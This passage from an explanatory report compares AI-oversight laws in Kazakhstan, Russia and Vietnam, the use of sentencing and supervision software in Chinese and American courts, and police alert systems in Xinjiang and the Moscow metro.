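President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). Article 8 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires owners, possessors and users to ensure "continuous control" over an AI system, to an extent that depends on their role. The law does not define control. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot shares this duty with the company that owns it, though presumably she has to do much less.

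The law also sorts systems by autonomy, similar to Baum and Laux's distinction. With low autonomy, a person always makes the final choice and is therefore in the loop. With medium autonomy, the system decides, but a person on the loop can correct or cancel the decision. With high autonomy, correction or cancellation is "completely excluded or technically impossible".

The law does not ban this last category, but leaves the conditions for creating and operating such systems to other laws. It is hard to see how anyone could exercise continuous control over a system whose decisions nobody can correct. A company could hardly sell one for a high-risk use in the EU, where Article 14 calls for an override.

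Kazakhstan bans AI that manipulates people, exploits their vulnerabilities or uses biometric data to classify them for discriminatory purposes. It also bans scoring people by their social behaviour and detecting their emotions without consent, except "in cases provided for by the laws". The law has no general exemption for defence or security, but under these exceptions parliament could pass an ordinary statute allowing a ministry, for example, to score citizens.

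### Russia: control over developers

Russia started with a much broader plan. In March 2026 the digital ministry published a draft AI framework law and invited comments until 15 April, according to the law firm KKMP. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the drafters dropped the liability provisions after a presidential council on civil law objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code. In June the ministry also removed the section on user rights, which would have placed duties on businesses that sell goods or services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development excluded user right provisions from Bill*.

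The Duma, the lower house, adopted the shorter text on 8 July. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the official portal published the signed law on 26 July. The law's main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and others follow in March 2027. Existing systems have until September 2032 to comply.

The law covers only large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Denuo notes that this leaves out computer vision, so the law does not apply to the facial recognition cameras in Moscow's metro. The definition of a model includes a human operator who sets its targets, but the law's main duties concern security, documentation and the origin of models rather than human supervision.

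Control in the Russian law mainly means the state's control over developers. Models with "sovereign" or "national" status get state support and access to data. To qualify, a Russian company must develop the model, user requests must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the model must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian moral values". The government can allow only these models in certain settings, such as its own information systems. This sense of control resembles the Chinese use of "controllable" to mean independent of other countries.

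Russians do have an older right against automated decisions. Article 16 of the 2006 law on personal data prohibits decisions with legal consequences based solely on automated processing, unless the person consents in writing or a federal law allows it. The organisation making the decision must explain the procedure and consider objections. The article is about a decade older than the GDPR, so such rights are not new to authoritarian states. But the exception for federal laws lets the state authorise its own automated decisions.

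### Beside Article 14 of the EU Act

| Closest clause | Same as in Article 14 | Missing | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Article 14: providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and intervene | The duty falls on the provider and starts with the design | The list of five abilities, including awareness of automation bias and a stop function; two people for a biometric match | A ban, in Article 7, on disabling or falsifying oversight |
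| Kazakhstan, Article 8: owners, possessors and users ensure continuous control | People must keep control while the system is in use | A specific design duty; a guaranteed override | The duty applies at every level of risk and to ordinary users |
| Russia: developers of sovereign and national models set rules for using, updating and decommissioning them | Developers must set out the system's limits | An overseer; a power to override | A check against traditional values |

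Only the Vietnamese clause closely resembles the EU's, though it omits the EU's provisions on what the overseer should understand. An official inspecting a hospital could ask whether someone can stop its surgical robot, but the clause gives no basis for asking whether that person understands the robot's warnings or knows about automation bias.

Vietnam's duties will nevertheless bind companies before the EU's postponed ones do. Existing systems on the list must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

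### A refused loan in three countries

Suppose software at a Vietnamese bank rejects a nurse's loan application without human review. Once the transition period ends, the bank must have someone who can intervene, but the nurse cannot demand that this person review her case. She can claim compensation if she proves that the refusal caused her damage.

In Almaty, the bank must tell her how the automated processing works and that she may be able to object. She can also ask for an explanation, but the bank sets some of the terms for this in its user agreement. The law gives these rights to "users", and defines a user as someone who uses the system for a particular task. If she applied at the counter, the clerk used the software, so she may not count as a user. A sympathetic court could reply that Article 7 refers to users "in relation to whom decisions are made", which makes most sense if it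 includes applicants like her. The law leaves the requirements for fully automated decisions to the legislation on personal data.

In Kazan, the new AI law probably would not help her, because ordinary scoring software is not a large general-purpose model. She would have to object to the bank under the 2006 law.

### Who enforces the rules

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement and answers to the government. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* describes an earlier version that also gave a National AI Commission the power to inspect and intervene. The plan for an independent committee was dropped, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The Ministry of Public Security decides on the highest tier of controlled trials of new systems, so the police have a formal role in supervising AI as well as using it.

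In Kazakhstan, one central executive body makes AI policy, writes the rules and supervises compliance. It works within policy directions set by the president. In Russia, the government decides how to check models and grant them their status. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that responsibility for the results of neural networks is among the issues left to later regulations.

Executives also supervise AI in democracies, through bodies such as the EU's AI Office and the US Office of Management and Budget. But people who disagree with those two bodies can turn to courts and legislatures that the executive does not control, whereas in Vietnam the Communist Party leads the courts, the legislature and the government.

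Vietnamese providers must notify the ministry about their medium- and high-risk AI systems through an online portal, but the portal had not opened by 5 June, five weeks after the decree took effect, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Notification is a self-declaration, and the portal issues an identification code automatically.

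Penalties are uncertain too. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reported that a draft of the Vietnamese law included fines of up to 2 per cent of a company's annual revenue, but the final law lets the government set administrative penalties. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) describes fines of up to 200 million dong, under 8,000 dollars, for violations in the digital technology industry from 22 December 2026. It is unclear whether these fines apply when an AI system has no human overseer, because the AI law replaced the AI chapter of the older law on that industry.

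It is too early to judge any of the three laws by its enforcement. Most Vietnamese systems are still in their transition period, and the Russian law has been in force for three months. A better test of Russian oversight is whether judges have used the older Russian right against state agencies, since they have had almost twenty years to apply it.

### Reputation or discipline

Governments may adopt such laws largely for trade and reputation. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the Vietnamese law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread to other countries. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that many of the law's concepts come from the EU's AI Act. Vietnam also wants to help shape global standards, and Kazakhstan's law lists attracting investment among its objectives.

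The changes Vietnam made to the text it copied are better evidence of a wish to reassure foreign partners than the copying itself, because drafters everywhere borrow from existing laws to save work. Vietnam kept the risk classes and the principle of human oversight but dropped the independent committee and the revenue-based fines. A government that mainly wanted to reassure foreign partners might make these changes, but so might one that wanted to ease the burden on its start-ups, as Vietnam openly does. Russia also fits the explanation, because it has less to gain from European approval while under Western sanctions and it adopted the least oversight language of the three. But three countries are too few to establish a pattern.

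The other explanation is that these laws discipline companies and lower officials. Vietnam's compensation rule could discipline companies, since a hospital that must pay even when it has followed every rule has a reason to choose safer systems. Article 27 is the main tool for disciplining officials, because it makes them answerable for decisions they make with AI. The provinces have started to add their own rules. Duy Dũng reports in *Cao Bang issues a framework to manage officials and civil servants* that in December 2025 the head of Cao Bang province signed a framework for AI use in its state agencies.

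This is upward accountability, and it may lead a clerk to read the file more carefully because she expects her superior to check her decisions. But Article 27 makes her responsible without guaranteeing her the time or information to review the software's results, so she could also become Elish's "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors she had little chance to catch. There is even less evidence that Kazakhstan's law disciplines anyone, because it leaves both compensation and penalties to other laws.

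Article 28 of Vietnam's law requires authorities to publish inspection conclusions and penalty decisions, as far as other laws allow. Once the main duties apply in March 2027, outsiders should be able to see from these records whether the ministry ever penalises a public agency, or only companies.

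## Judges and software in China and the United States

People who lose a loan or a benefit because of software can often challenge the decision in court. But judges also use software to check evidence, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or draft judgments. The official position in both China and the United States is that the judge makes the decision with the software's help. In many Chinese courts, the same software also alerts the judge's superiors to sensitive cases and unusual drafts. American courts mostly rely on the parties to spot mistakes and appeal.

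### The judge's responsibility in China

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI to decide a case in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only for reference. They may decline to use the software or stop using it, and whoever makes the decision remains responsible for it.

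The same opinions encourage courts to develop AI that warns of departures from the usual standards of judgment, detects irregularities and helps prevent corruption. The article that limits AI to a supporting role mentions both adjudication and "judicial supervision and management". The software's users therefore include both judges and the court leaders who supervise them.

The Court's president, Zhang Jun, restated the rule before the national legislature in March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that courts must develop AI-assisted trial systems prudently, that AI must keep its "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. His remarks were more than personal opinion, because senior party leaders review the Court's work report before he delivers it (Zhu, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, 2026).

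Under a reform that began in 2015, judges in China bear lifelong personal responsibility for the quality of the cases they decide. A judge who copies a wrong sentence from software today may therefore have to account for it decades later.

The Supreme People's Court is now drafting more detailed rules on AI in trials. In November 2026 it consulted legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials, including some from the police ministry and the party commission that oversees the courts. The Court reports that they agreed on a "judge-led, technology-assisted" approach in which courts must never pursue efficiency at the expense of quality. It says they also agreed that courts must hold judges responsible for trials and court leaders responsible for supervising them. Some participants asked for a separate chapter on prohibited uses, and others asked for more consultation with frontline judges.

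### From the police file to the sentence

Shanghai's 206 System is one of the best-known Chinese systems for criminal cases. The city's High People's Court began developing it in 2017 with iFlytek, a company that specialises in voice recognition. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), more than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlytek employees on the legal standards to build into it. Suppose the police in Shanghai suspect a man of stealing a motorbike. The system can play a part at each stage of his case:

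1. The police submit their file, and the software checks whether it contains every type of evidence that the offence requires. It can also check whether they followed the procedures for collecting evidence.
2. A prosecutor considers whether to detain the man. The software helps to assess whether the case meets the conditions for arrest and finds similar cases.
3. The prosecutor prepares a sentencing recommendation. The software compares the case with past judgments on more than 50 variables, such as the man's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him, and suggests a sentence.
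4. At the trial, the software finds and displays evidence for the judge. It can also suggest a sentence to the judge and draft some documents.
5. The system records each step that officials take in it, and makes audio and video recordings of meetings, including those where judges discuss the verdict.

The evidence check addresses a weakness of Chinese criminal trials. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?*, notes that courts are administratively weaker than the police and that judges find it hard to contest police evidence. A shared standard gives judges firmer grounds for rejecting a case file with weak evidence. The police and prosecutors resisted the extra work, which suggests that the check had some effect on them. But the software can detect a missing confession much more easily than a false one, so a Shanghai police officer overstated its effect in saying that it made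 false evidence impossible to create.

Some courts add an alert for unusual sentences. The High People's Court of Jiangsu province has a platform that predicts the sentence, compares it with the actual one and calculates a "deviance ratio". If the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. For example, if the platform predicts 20 months for a burglary and the judge decides on 30, the ratio would be 50 per cent, assuming it is the difference divided by the prediction. This would trigger a warning if the threshold were 30 per cent.

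In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo studied such systems through fieldwork and documents. Judges must search for similar cases before ruling, and internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. If a draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the judge must justify the departure to the court's leaders before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a correction. Judges at one court in Jiangsu used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe software that drafts whole judgments.

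A compulsory search is hard to reconcile with the judge's right under the 2022 opinions to decline the software's help. The judge can still formally depart from the norm, but must defend doing so to someone with influence over their career. Fieldwork like Luo's can show that this pressure exists, but not how often it changes a sentence.

### Prosecutors and the first number on the screen

Prosecutors' use of these tools matters especially in China because defendants accept guilt in return for leniency in 87 per cent of criminal cases. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, studied the 206 System using fieldwork and data from Shanghai's prosecution service. They describe how prosecutors may show a defendant the predicted sentence, perhaps three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end if the defendant pleads guilty.

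Cases took 23 per cent less time when prosecutors used AI. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, and 65.6 per cent of those made without it. Wu and Lin take this as a sign of real improvement, including more consistent sentences. Prosecutors may also have used the tool more in straightforward cases, or judges may have agreed more often because their own software suggested a similar sentence. The acceptance rate therefore does not show that the AI-supported recommendations were fairer.

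The fieldwork identified three problems. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. After seeing the software's recommendation, prosecutors found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts called for a different sentence. Anchoring is similar to automation bias, but a number can anchor people even if they don't particularly trust its source.

The second problem is that officials can shift the blame for a wrong sentence. The prosecutor can blame the software, the judge can blame the prosecutor, and the developer can blame the officials who relied on its product. China's rule of lifelong responsibility should prevent this, at least for judges. But the rule may also make judges more inclined to follow the software's suggestion, because following the usual range is easier to defend than departing from it alone.

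Third, the 206 System weakens the defence. Defence lawyers have no access to it, cannot challenge its algorithms and often do not know that the prosecutor has used it. They can buy research tools that predict outcomes from past cases, but these do not show what the prosecutor saw. A defendant who hears "three to five years" in a plea negotiation therefore has little basis for arguing that the prediction rests on the wrong cases.

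Wu and Lin trace many of these problems to the way officials use the technology. They propose that judges form an initial opinion before consulting the AI, and that the defence have access to the tools. Forming an opinion first could reduce anchoring without changing the software. Giving the defence access would require the authorities and their suppliers to give up some secrecy.

### How the software helps to supervise judges

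Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that court software in China also builds political supervision into judging. The argument starts from a problem that the 2015 reform created. Previously, a court leader had to sign a judgment before it became valid, even if the leader had not attended the hearing. The reform took this power away from court leaders but left them responsible for supervising four types of sensitive case:

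- group disputes that may affect social stability
- difficult cases with a large impact on society
- cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one
- cases in which someone has accused the judge of breaking the rules

Chinese court leaders did not know how far they could intervene in cases. They risked being accused of interference if they stepped in and losing control of a sensitive case if they stayed out. The Supreme People's Court gave them a list of permitted measures in 2021, and by then some courts had already built such measures into their software.

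The platform of the Intermediate People's Court in Yibin, Sichuan province, screens each new case with a decision tree to identify those of the four types. It flags these cases to a court leader, who must choose a measure from a menu or give reasons for rejecting the flag. The leader can read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to report or, if necessary, replace the judge. But the leader may not simply rewrite the ruling, and must take any disagreement to a meeting of judges or the court's adjudication committee.

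The platform records what the leader does, including any failure to respond. It can send especially sensitive cases to the next higher court. If a judge misses a deadline or makes another procedural error, the platform can freeze the case until a leader has reviewed it. A similar platform in Jiangxi province checks for problems at 41 points in the judicial process.

According to Papagianneas, the party-state wants courts to settle ordinary disputes predictably by law, but also to be able to intervene when its own interests are at stake. The software serves both aims because it leaves most cases to the judge and lets court leaders intervene in the rest in a controlled way. The supervisors are usually senior judges rather than outside party officials, but they are party members with political responsibilities.

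The judge is in the loop, because a judgment requires a judge. The court leader is on the loop, using the software to help monitor the judge. A higher court can in turn use the records to check whether the leader intervened properly.

Every legal system arguably has ways to correct judges and keep their rulings consistent. This is a good explanation for flagging cases that conflict with earlier decisions, but a weaker one for flagging group disputes that may affect social stability. Yibin's rules also cover cases in which one party is a government department of the same rank as the court. Under such rules, a lawsuit like that of the widower in Henan, who lost his allowance through a false match, could draw a court leader's attention because of the defendant.

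The evidence for Papagianneas's argument is strong on the purpose of the platforms but much weaker on their results, because it comes mainly from official reports, which describe how courts meant the platforms to work. Papagianneas makes no claim about their effect on judges. The reports do contain signs of resistance. Some courts in Jiangxi made little use of the platform, and lower-court judges were reluctant to object when a higher court changed their rulings. Other researchers found that court leaders avoided recording their interventions, although the rules required it. The software still does not capture a leader's phone call to a judge.

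### The Chinese case for the system

Chinese officials defend court software mainly by arguing that it makes judgments more consistent and leaves less room for corruption. Both arguments are serious. If two people steal similar motorbikes in similar circumstances, it is unfair for one to get six months and the other two years because they had different judges. A tool that shows the usual range of sentences can help a judge notice when a draft falls outside it.

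The argument about corruption draws on the period before the reform, when court leaders who approved judgments out of sight could change the result for a friend or a local official, and nobody could easily tell who had done it. Research that Papagianneas reviews found that personal responsibility and recorded interventions made judges more willing to resist pressure and leaders more careful about applying it. That research concerns the reform rather than the software, but the software could extend the reform's benefits if leaders have to work through it, since a permanent record deters anyone who wants to influence a case secretly.

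Chinese courts handled about 37.5 million cases in 2025, 10.8 per cent more than in 2024. Shenzhen has 1,173 judges for more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. After the city introduced an AI system in June 2024, its courts concluded 87,000 civil and commercial cases in three months, up 31 per cent from a year earlier. The software probably contributed to the increase, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of other changes in the courts.

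In the Shenzhen system, unlike with the prosecutors' sentencing tool, the judge reaches a preliminary decision before a language model drafts the reasons. The judge then revises the draft. According to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), courts have used the system in more than 600,000 cases, and the Supreme People's Court is testing it in 23 courts before a national launch.

This order avoids anchoring the judge's decision on the model's answer, but it creates another risk. Liu Zhuang of the University of Hong Kong, who interviewed about twenty judges and developers, worries about an "echo of bias". Judges sometimes change their minds when they try to write down their reasons and find them weak. A model that produces a persuasive argument for whatever the judge has decided could remove this check. Liu says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm the effect, and on balance he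 favours the system, partly because judges already use commercial chatbots privately.

Consistent sentences are fair only if the sentences the software treats as normal are fair. If courts have been too harsh on migrant workers, for example, an alert may discourage a judge from treating one more fairly. Outsiders could look for such patterns in published judgments, but courts put only about 5 million online in 2023, down from 19.2 million in 2020. The number rose to nearly 11 million in 2025. Liu recommends publishing all judgments, which would let people outside the courts test the claim that the software makes sentencing more consistent.

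### Loomis and the required warnings

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the scores put him at high risk. The judge mentioned them when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

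Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could see his scores and many of the answers behind them, but the company kept secret how the tool weighted those answers. He also objected that COMPAS relied on data about groups of people and took his gender into account.

The court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the information about himself, and that the judge had given other reasons and said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge has to explain the sentence with factors independent of the score. The report that contains the score must also warn the judge that:

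- the company treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it calculates the scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin
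- its makers did not design it for sentencing, but for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole

These warnings give judges reasons to be cautious but no guidance on how much to discount a score. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment argued that they were therefore unlikely to make judges much more sceptical. The limits on using scores are also blurry. A judge may use a score to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and that assessment will often affect whether the person goes to prison.

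The ruling binds only Wisconsin courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017. Other states have their own rules on risk scores.

### What American judges did with risk scores

The first large studies of how American judges use software looked at tools that add up points for things like age and past convictions. These tools are far simpler than current AI, but the studies are still useful because they observed judges making real decisions over several years.

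A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, 90 per cent of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail, but only 29 per cent were at the first bail decision. The law changed judges' practice at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new offences also increased.

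Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges were more likely to override recommendations of release without money bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Human discretion therefore introduced a disparity between people with the same risk level, although it can also correct a score that leaves out something important.

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing across the state in 2002. Its legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25 per cent of property and drug offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how sentences changed after judges began to receive the scores. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no clear fall in imprisonment or reoffending.

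This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk because of their age. Not all these departures were mistakes, because the score measured only risk, while the judge also had to decide what punishment was deserved. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still consider him less to blame than a 40-year-old man.

Neither state assigned the scores at random, so other changes could have affected the results. Researchers avoided this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a randomised trial that began in 2017. The case number determined whether the court official deciding on bail at a defendant's first hearing received a report from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool. The report rated the risk of a missed court date and of a new offence from 1 to 6, flagged a risk of violence and recommended conditions for release.

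Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). On average, the report had little effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They found some evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men it rated as risky.

A newer analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), found that the reports did not make decisions on cash bail significantly more accurate. It also simulated replacing the human with the risk tool or a large language model, and both did worse. The language model was older, so this result is weak evidence of what the strongest models could do in late 2026.

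Other evidence is less favourable to human judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in another American court system. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better. The places, tools and measures of error differ from those in Dane County, so these studies cannot establish whether judges or algorithms are better in general. They do show that some judges use the power to override much better than others.

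American judges' staff have also begun to use generative AI. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern and a law clerk had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help draft the rulings. Both judges had issued the drafts before their usual checks were complete. The judges signed the rulings without catching the errors, but lawyers in the cases could read the rulings and object, and a senator could publicly demand an explanation.

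### What it costs to disagree

A judge's freedom to disregard software depends on what happens afterwards.

| Setting | What the judge must do to depart from the software | Who can react |
|---|---|---|
| Bail under Kentucky's 2011 law | Give a reason | The parties, a higher court, voters |
| Sentencing in Wisconsin after *Loomis* | Nothing extra; the sentence always needs reasons independent of the score | The parties, a higher court, voters |
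| Chinese courts with deviation alerts | Justify the draft to court leaders | Court leaders, a higher court, the parties |
| Shenzhen's drafting system | Edit or discard the draft reasons | Court leaders, a higher court, the parties |

Wisconsin judges have to justify relying on the software, because a sentence based on the score alone is open to appeal, whereas judges in Chinese courts with deviation alerts have to justify departing from it. Kentucky's law also required reasons for a departure, but judges only had to state one, and the 29 per cent figure suggests that this did little to deter departures.

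An alert to a superior is likely to influence a judge more than having to give a written reason, even if the judge writes only a few lines in either case. Chinese court leaders affect judges' careers, and courts evaluate how well those leaders supervise. A leader who accepts an unusual sentence therefore shares some of the risk if it turns out badly. The easiest course for both judge and leader is to bring the draft back into the normal range.

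American judges face pressure from outside the courts. Voters elect judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin, and the legislature chooses them in Virginia. A judge who releases someone against the software's advice may lose an election if that person commits a murder, but few voters will hear about a harmless person who stayed in jail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright found that a recommendation for leniency made Kentucky judges more lenient. She attributes this to judges being able to blame the recommendation if something went wrong. Outside accountability can therefore also push judges to follow the software, or to detain people when they couldn't blame the software for a release.

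Defendants can appeal in both countries. A Chinese appeal court can re-examine the facts as well as the law, which is in principle a strong check. But reversals count against the lower court in its performance evaluation, which gives its judges another reason to stay near the norm. Luo also argues that appeals are losing some of their meaning because judgments that conform to the software already look legitimate. An American appeal court usually gives the sentencing judge a lot of latitude. Loomis lost his appeal.

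Loomis could at least challenge the score in court. A defendant in Wisconsin sees the score in the sentencing report and can point out, for example, that it counts someone else's conviction. In Shanghai, the same mistake could affect the sentence a prosecutor offers for a guilty plea, and the defence lawyer might never learn that software had suggested the sentence.

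## Police acting on computer alerts in Xinjiang, Moscow and Britain

Police officers often have to act on a computer's alert while the person is still walking past, whereas a judge can usually consider a risk score with the case file at hand. In Xinjiang, Moscow and Britain, software flags people and an officer decides whether to question or detain them, so all three have a human in the loop. But the officers check different things and face very different risks if they let a flagged person go.

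| | Xinjiang, 2017–2019 | Moscow metro | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Checkpoints, phones, vehicles, electricity use, home visits | Faces in the metro; a wanted list | Faces passing a signposted camera; a watchlist |
| Alert | Unusual behaviour or a suspicious contact | A match with the list | A match with the watchlist |
| Check | An official questions the person and fills in a form | Police stop the person and confirm who it is | A trained officer reviews the match; officers on the street decide |
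| Action | Surveillance, a camp or criminal detention | Detention, sometimes a charge | Nothing, a conversation or an arrest |
| Complaint | No formal route | Russian courts | Police complaint, regulators, courts |

### How alerts reach officials in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. From 2013 some Uyghurs carried out deadly attacks on civilians, and the authorities responded with a campaign against terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites credible estimates that the authorities held up to a million people in "political education" camps.

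Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that connects officials to the platform and reverse engineered it with a security company. The team never logged in, so it learned a lot about what officials have to do in the app but little about the central system.

If a family uses much more electricity than usual, the app sends an official the dates and the meter reading. The official asks the family for an explanation and picks one from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". She then records whether the police should investigate further. Other alerts concern phones that have dropped off the network, people who stay abroad too long and drivers who refuel a car registered to someone else.

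Much of the app seems to follow simple if-then rules, and a researcher at Human Rights Watch called the system "crude and labor-intensive". The app's menus also let an official record an innocent reason, though it is less clear whether officials felt free to choose one. The app does not quite fit the claim by James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, that the platform replaces human judgement with AI.

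### One week in June 2017

In 2019 ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published four leaked bulletins about the platform. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. In that week the platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". After "verification", officials reported these outcomes:

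| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Officials could not yet detain them | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials cleared. Some may be among the 419 who are missing from its totals, and the annexes, which the published translation leaves out, may mention others. But even if officials cleared all 419, that would be less than 2% of the people flagged.

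"Verification" seems to have meant finding people more than checking whether the platform was right about them. The bulletin lists six problems that came up during the checks, and none is that the platform had flagged someone innocent. Most concern people who had moved away, phones and identity papers that did not match their users, and dead people whose papers others still used. Another is that public officials and students were "difficult to handle".

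The party committee criticised the checks as lax and told local leaders to supervise them personally. It also ordered officials to enter people they found unreliable into the platform, which could then raise new alerts about them. Public officials with no problem on record could settle the matter with their employer and write a guarantee, but the bulletin describes no such procedure for farmers or shopkeepers.

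A second bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), sets out what to do in doubtful cases. The platform had screened almost 1.9 million Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app, and picked out 40,557 with "harmful" tags. Officials had to investigate them one by one and report within three days. Kashgar prefecture alone had 15,635 of them, or more than 5,000 to investigate per day. If officials could not yet rule out suspicion, they had to put the person in "concentrated training", and the short deadline must have left them unsure about many people.

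### Pressure from above and no way to complain

The app also scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks and let superiors monitor them. According to Human Rights Watch, failing to meet the campaign's demands could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. When an officer submitted information, the app logged identifying details and the officer's location, so if a cleared person later committed a crime, superiors could probably find out who had cleared him.

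This is a severe form of upward accountability. Officials had to answer for every alert, but only to people who wanted more detentions.

Flagged people had no formal way to find out what information the platform held about them or to obtain redress. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim was released after several weeks in police detention and moved around freely for a week. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to the station. When he protested that they had released him because he was innocent, an officer told him that they updated the list every day and agreed that he should stay at home.

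The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London told the *Guardian* that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational training centres that fully guaranteed trainees' personal freedom. It added that there had been no terrorist incident in the region for three years.

The bulletins are probably genuine. Mulvenon told ICIJ that they match the format of classified Chinese documents exactly, and linguists also examined them. The app is separate evidence of the same chain of alerts and reports, and its digital signature matches that of a company the platform's developer then owned. Even if attacks stopped, as the embassy says, that would not show that the platform flagged the right people. Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours the platform singled out had no clear link to terrorism.

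Outsiders know much less about the platform's use since 2019. In December 2019 Xinjiang's governor said that all the trainees had "graduated". A leaked list made public in 2020 named more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had flagged, but it dated from about 2018. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. According to Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, the study of six AI systems that includes the platform also found gaps in the information about its oversight and safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials now clear more of the people it flags.

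### Moscow: protesters on the wanted list

Moscow had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 street cameras by September 2017 and added it to the metro in spring 2018. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes the best-documented arrest. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist holding a banner. Police found photographs and a video of his protest while routinely monitoring the internet.

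A few days later police arrested Glukhin on a metro train. They told him that he was on the wanted list and that the metro's cameras had identified him. A Russian court fined him for holding a solo demonstration without notifying the authorities in advance.

The cameras had identified the man correctly, so a more careful comparison of the faces would not have helped him. He objected to the police looking for him at all. An officer on a platform can correct a false match but is in no position to decide that a peaceful protester should not be on the list.

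The police used the same method three years later. Two Moscow officers testified that on 22 August 2022 an operator of Sfera, the metro's system, texted them that a woman listed in Sfera for taking part in a rally had just entered Novoperedelkino station. They asked her to leave the train and took her to a police unit. According to Bernard, the six-system study describes how police used Sfera to find people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before new ones.

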